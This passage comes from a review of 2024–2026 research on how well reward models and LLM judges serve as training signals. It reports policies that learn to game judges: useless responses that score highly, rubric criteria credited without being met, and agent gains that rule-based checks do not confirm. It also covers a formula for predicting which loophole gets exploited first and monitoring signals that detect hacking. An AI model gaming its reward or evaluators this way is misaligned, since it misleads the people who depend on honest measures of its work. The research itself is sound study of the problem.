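The high scores in the last two rows are misleading. The reference score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 late responses from the policy based on Llama 3.1 8B and found that all of them used the same strategy, which earned high scores but gave the reader nothing of use. Even after they rewrote the reference's instructions to warn against this strategy, the reference still gave such responses high scores.

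The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that played no part in training. On the creative-writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. A second judge from the same company as the reference is therefore weak confirmation, since the two may make the same errors.

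The judges trained on the reference's reasoning probably inherited its weaknesses along with its strengths, so a policy that exploited a weakness in the small judge also exploited one in the reference. If so, the reasoning judges were the more faithful reward models by this experiment's standard, which is why their policies scored so highly. A low reference score can show that a reward model has failed to match the reference, but when the score stays high, someone still has to read the responses to check that they are good.

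### Cheap verifiers that work almost as well

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, each with a rubric listing criteria that a good answer should meet or avoid. A language model called the verifier decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted total. Three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, graded the finished policies as references but did not supply rewards or labels for training.

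Plesner and colleagues screened 52 verifiers and selected 12 for training. They measured agreement with the references by the F1 score, which is 1 if a verifier credits exactly the criteria that the reference credits. Agreement poorly predicted which verifier would train the best policy. On the mixed set of easier and harder medical questions, a policy trained with gpt-oss-20b scored 0.37, while one trained with Grok 4.20, which agreed less with the references, scored 0.46. A policy trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B scored 0.45.

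Very low agreement was a warning sign. LFM2 24B had an F1 of only 0.54 on the hard medical questions, and the smallest policy scored well below its starting point after training on LFM2's verdicts. But a verifier with decent agreement could fail too. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76, yet training on Gemma's verdicts produced one of the best policies, while training on Qwen's left the policy worse than before.

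One reason may be that the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), only compares responses to the same prompt. It samples several responses, eight here, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a verifier wrongly credits one criterion in all eight responses, every reward rises by the same amount and training is unaffected. If it makes the mistake only for the four longest responses, the policy learns to write at length, even though the verifier has made half as many errors and so has higher agreement. Plesner and colleagues note that F1 also ignores the weights of the criteria.

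To see how much an engineer might lose by economising, they compared two cheap choices with the best verifier in each setting.

| Choice | Average loss | Share of possible improvement | Saving in grading cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B throughout | 1.0 points | 95% | 98.8% |
| Cheapest verifier with at least 80% accuracy, where one exists | 2.7 points | 82% | 99.7% |

The savings are relative to the cost of the references' grading protocols. On a sample of medical questions, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $133.20 per 1,000 tasks and Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45. The loss was larger than average on the mixed medical questions, where the second choice fell 6.2 points short and captured less than half of the possible improvement.

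These results probably make the cheap verifiers look slightly better than they are. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well its policies scored, so someone choosing a verifier in advance should probably expect a loss of more than 1.0 point. They also did not repeat the runs under controlled conditions, so differences of a point or two could be chance. The experiment also doesn't show that a cheap verifier trains policies as well as a frontier one, because they did not use any of the three references to train a policy.

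### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies' measurements conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, agreement on a fixed set of responses did not identify the best judge to train on, and training on some judges with good agreement produced bad policies. The studies differ on how much harm an imperfect judge usually does.

The most obvious reason for the difference is the length of training. Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps of 960 responses each, or roughly 97,000 responses, while Liu and colleagues' longest runs used at least 1.2 million. Plesner and colleagues' learning rate was five times as high, which let the policy change faster and makes the gap smaller than it looks. Still, the useless strategy in Liu and colleagues' experiment took 700 steps or more to emerge, so a short run could easily have ended before any problem was visible. Plesner and colleagues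 say that their results may not extend to longer training and that they ran no dedicated test for exploitable biases.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics as Plesner and colleagues did but trained for longer, which helps to separate the explanations. They trained one set of policies on feedback from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 76 to 83% of criteria, and the other on feedback from gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with the panel on 92%.

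At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark that Plesner and colleagues also used, the policy trained with the weak verifier improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end of training.

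A rubric alone therefore does not prevent overoptimisation, and a weak verifier can look adequate for a while before it does harm. The kinds of mistake hardly changed during training. Both verifiers credited criteria that a response met only in part, left unstated, or matched only in topic, but the weak verifier did so about seven times as often.

The results also depend on which models stand in for the true reward. Plesner and colleagues used three reference models from different companies, which are less likely to share a blind spot than Liu and colleagues' single reference is to have one. Two experts also checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no mistakes, though this would not be surprising even if 5% of its verdicts were wrong. But all three references graded the policies with the rubrics used in training, so they did not measure anything the rubrics left out.

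Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong verifier to the starting model, but judges asked for an overall verdict without the rubric preferred the starting model. The trained policy covered more of the rubric's points while its responses became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Even a verifier that applied every criterion perfectly would have encouraged this, because the fault lay in the criteria themselves. A cheap verifier may recover nearly all the improvement that a rubric can measure, but it is unclear how much of that improvement a reader would notice.

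### When a program can check the answer

For some tasks, a program can check whether the policy succeeded, so the standard does not depend on a language model's judgment. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such checks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The tasks involved a web browser, a presentation program and the operating system. They came from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses rules to check the state of the computer after the agent finishes.

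SeekJudge is a 9-billion-parameter reward model trained on records of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash judging agents' attempts. Wan and colleagues compared it with two earlier judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. During policy training, each attempt received one verdict from the judge and another from the rules, but only the judge's verdict affected the policy. If the policy learns to pass the judge without doing the task, its pass rate should rise faster under the judge than under the rules.

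The table gives results, in percentage points, for policies based on Qwen3-VL-8B after 75 steps. The last column is the success rate on tasks the policies had not trained on, averaged over evaluations during training.

| Judge | Gain according to judge | Gain according to rules | Unconfirmed gain | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | 25.1% |
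| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 25.6% |
| Rules only | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 30.2% |

About five sixths of the improvement that CUAJudge measured was not real by the standard of the rules, although the judges' scores alone would have made it look like by far the best teacher. CUAJudge was 7 points stricter than the rules at the start of training and 18 points more lenient by the end, so an audit of the untrained policy's attempts would have found it too strict.

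A small unconfirmed gain doesn't make a judge good for training policies either. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed gain, but the policies trained with it did no better on new tasks than those trained with CUAJudge. OS-Themis rejected many successful attempts throughout, so its policies had little reward to learn from.

Policies trained with SeekJudge did at least as well on new tasks as those trained on the rules used for the final test. Across two base models and three domains, their advantage averaged 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2. The policies trained on the rules did better on the training tasks, so they may have learned more that was specific to those tasks. SeekJudge also gave partial credit, while the rules scored each attempt only as a pass or a fail. When Wan and colleagues reduced SeekJudge's reward to pass or fail in one domain, success on new tasks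 fell from 38.8% to 35.9%, still above the 30.4% for policies trained on the rules.

The rules can be wrong. On another benchmark, a strong language-model judge disagreed with the rules about 71 attempts, and a person who did not know which verdict came from which sided with the judge on 48 of them. Some of SeekJudge's unconfirmed 4.2 points may be real successes that the rules missed. Missed successes are less likely to explain a 25-point gap that opened up during training on the judge.

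The last step of SeekJudge's scoring, which combines several ratings into one number, was fitted to about 1,000 attempts labelled by the same rules. This probably brought its verdicts closer to those of the rules. A version fitted on other data also beat the rules on new tasks, with 36.5% success, in the one setting where Wan and colleagues tried it, so the main result does not seem to depend on the rules' labels.

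### How well benchmarks predict the result of training

Training a policy on every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so engineers usually pick one by its score on a benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well such scores predict the trained policy's performance. Most of their benchmark's prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model has to score the good one highest, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

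Malik and colleagues' results depend on how the reward model is used. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses from a fixed policy, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. They then trained policies on 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. The benchmark could identify the worst of these reward models but not the best. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

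Best-of-16 sampling is easier to predict than PPO, and the work of Gao and colleagues suggests this is because it stays closer to the starting policy. By their formula, its KL divergence from that policy is only 1.8, and it only picks from responses that the starting policy generates. PPO can move the policy to responses unlike any in the benchmark.

Some top-scoring reward models produced poor policies. These reward models had been built from a different base model than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. They advise engineers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train one from their own base model, instead of using the existing reward model directly.

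Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) report a stronger link in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 human choices between chatbot responses, along with questions whose answers a program can check. They used each of nine reward models to pick preferred and rejected responses to the same 8,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models, without knowing which was which.

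Accuracy on the human choices predicted the votes better than any other measure tried, with a correlation of 0.77. Using a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories instead of its average accuracy raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area, however good the reward model is elsewhere. Scores on the original RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the votes. All nine reward models were popular and had scored well on RewardBench, but voters rated four of the nine policies trained on them no higher than the model they started from.

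Frick and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.77 across only nine reward models, which is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.95. They also compared many measures and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate the link. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of choices between responses from the starting model. The policy never gets a reward for anything new it writes, so overoptimisation had less chance to occur than with PPO or GRPO. The result therefore does not contradict the weaker link that Malik and colleagues found.

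Other evidence suggests that accuracy is a weak guide once the policy trains on live rewards. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model pushed the policy towards longer and longer responses, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. This fits the earlier finding that accuracy is a poor indicator of reward variance and rare errors.

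*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that explain their verdicts. Their accuracy on one data set, HelpSteer3, ranged only from 73 to 76%, and across three benchmarks accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of the trained policies. A score that also considered the reasons for each verdict had a correlation of 0.95 on HelpSteer3. This is plausible because a right verdict for the wrong reason is less likely to carry over to new responses. It also matches the advantage of Liu and colleagues' judges that had learned the reference's reasoning. However, reasons that look sound can still carry a shared weakness, as they did with those judges.

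### Foreseeing which weakness a policy will exploit

Average accuracy is a blunt measure, so it may be better to look for particular weaknesses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) showed that one can sometimes predict which weakness a policy will exploit first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. They detected when the judge was accepting worthless responses by checking the answers with a program that had no influence on training.

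Their prediction rests on the fact that a policy can only learn from a worthless response if it happens to write one and the judge happens to accept it. For each known type, they multiplied the two probabilities:

exposure = responses per step × how often the starting policy writes it × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose there are 256 responses per step. A type of response that makes up 2% of them and passes the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. Another type that makes up 1% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The first type should therefore take over sooner, even though the judge rejects a larger share of it.

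Across 36 runs with seven judges, the policy learned to exploit the judge in 12. The type it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the type the judge accepted most often in only 6. Exposure also correctly predicted which type the policy exploited first in six further runs that pitted frequency against acceptance, and in three of four runs in which a rule blocked one type.

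Greater accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect a judge from being exploited. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one, because the more accurate judge was more likely to accept a few types of worthless response.

All the failures occurred on hard problems. GRPO reinforces a rewarded response more strongly when fewer others in its group are rewarded. If a worthless response is the only one of eight to be rewarded, its advantage is 2.5, compared with 0.5 if six of the eight are rewarded. On easy problems, most groups contain several correct answers, so a worthless response that the judge wrongly rewards gets only a small advantage.

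Lyu and colleagues had to make these failures more likely in order to study them, so they first trained the policy to write occasional worthless responses, which the original model almost never wrote. Without this training, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. Exposure also predicts only the first weakness that the policy learns to exploit, and in some runs the policy later switched to a type that the judge accepted more readily. The method also needs a list of weaknesses to check. An audit would have missed the strategy that emerged after 700 steps in Liu and colleagues' experiment unless that strategy was already on the list.

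Mahmoud and colleagues therefore monitor training for problems with a signal that requires neither a list nor a second judge. The policy writes responses after seeing the rubric, and they compare how likely it was to write those responses with the rubric and without it. As the policy learns what the rubric requires, the difference between the two likelihoods shrinks and the signal rises. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the reward from the weak verifiers kept rising to the end. With the strong verifier, the signal was still improving when training stopped, although judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training.
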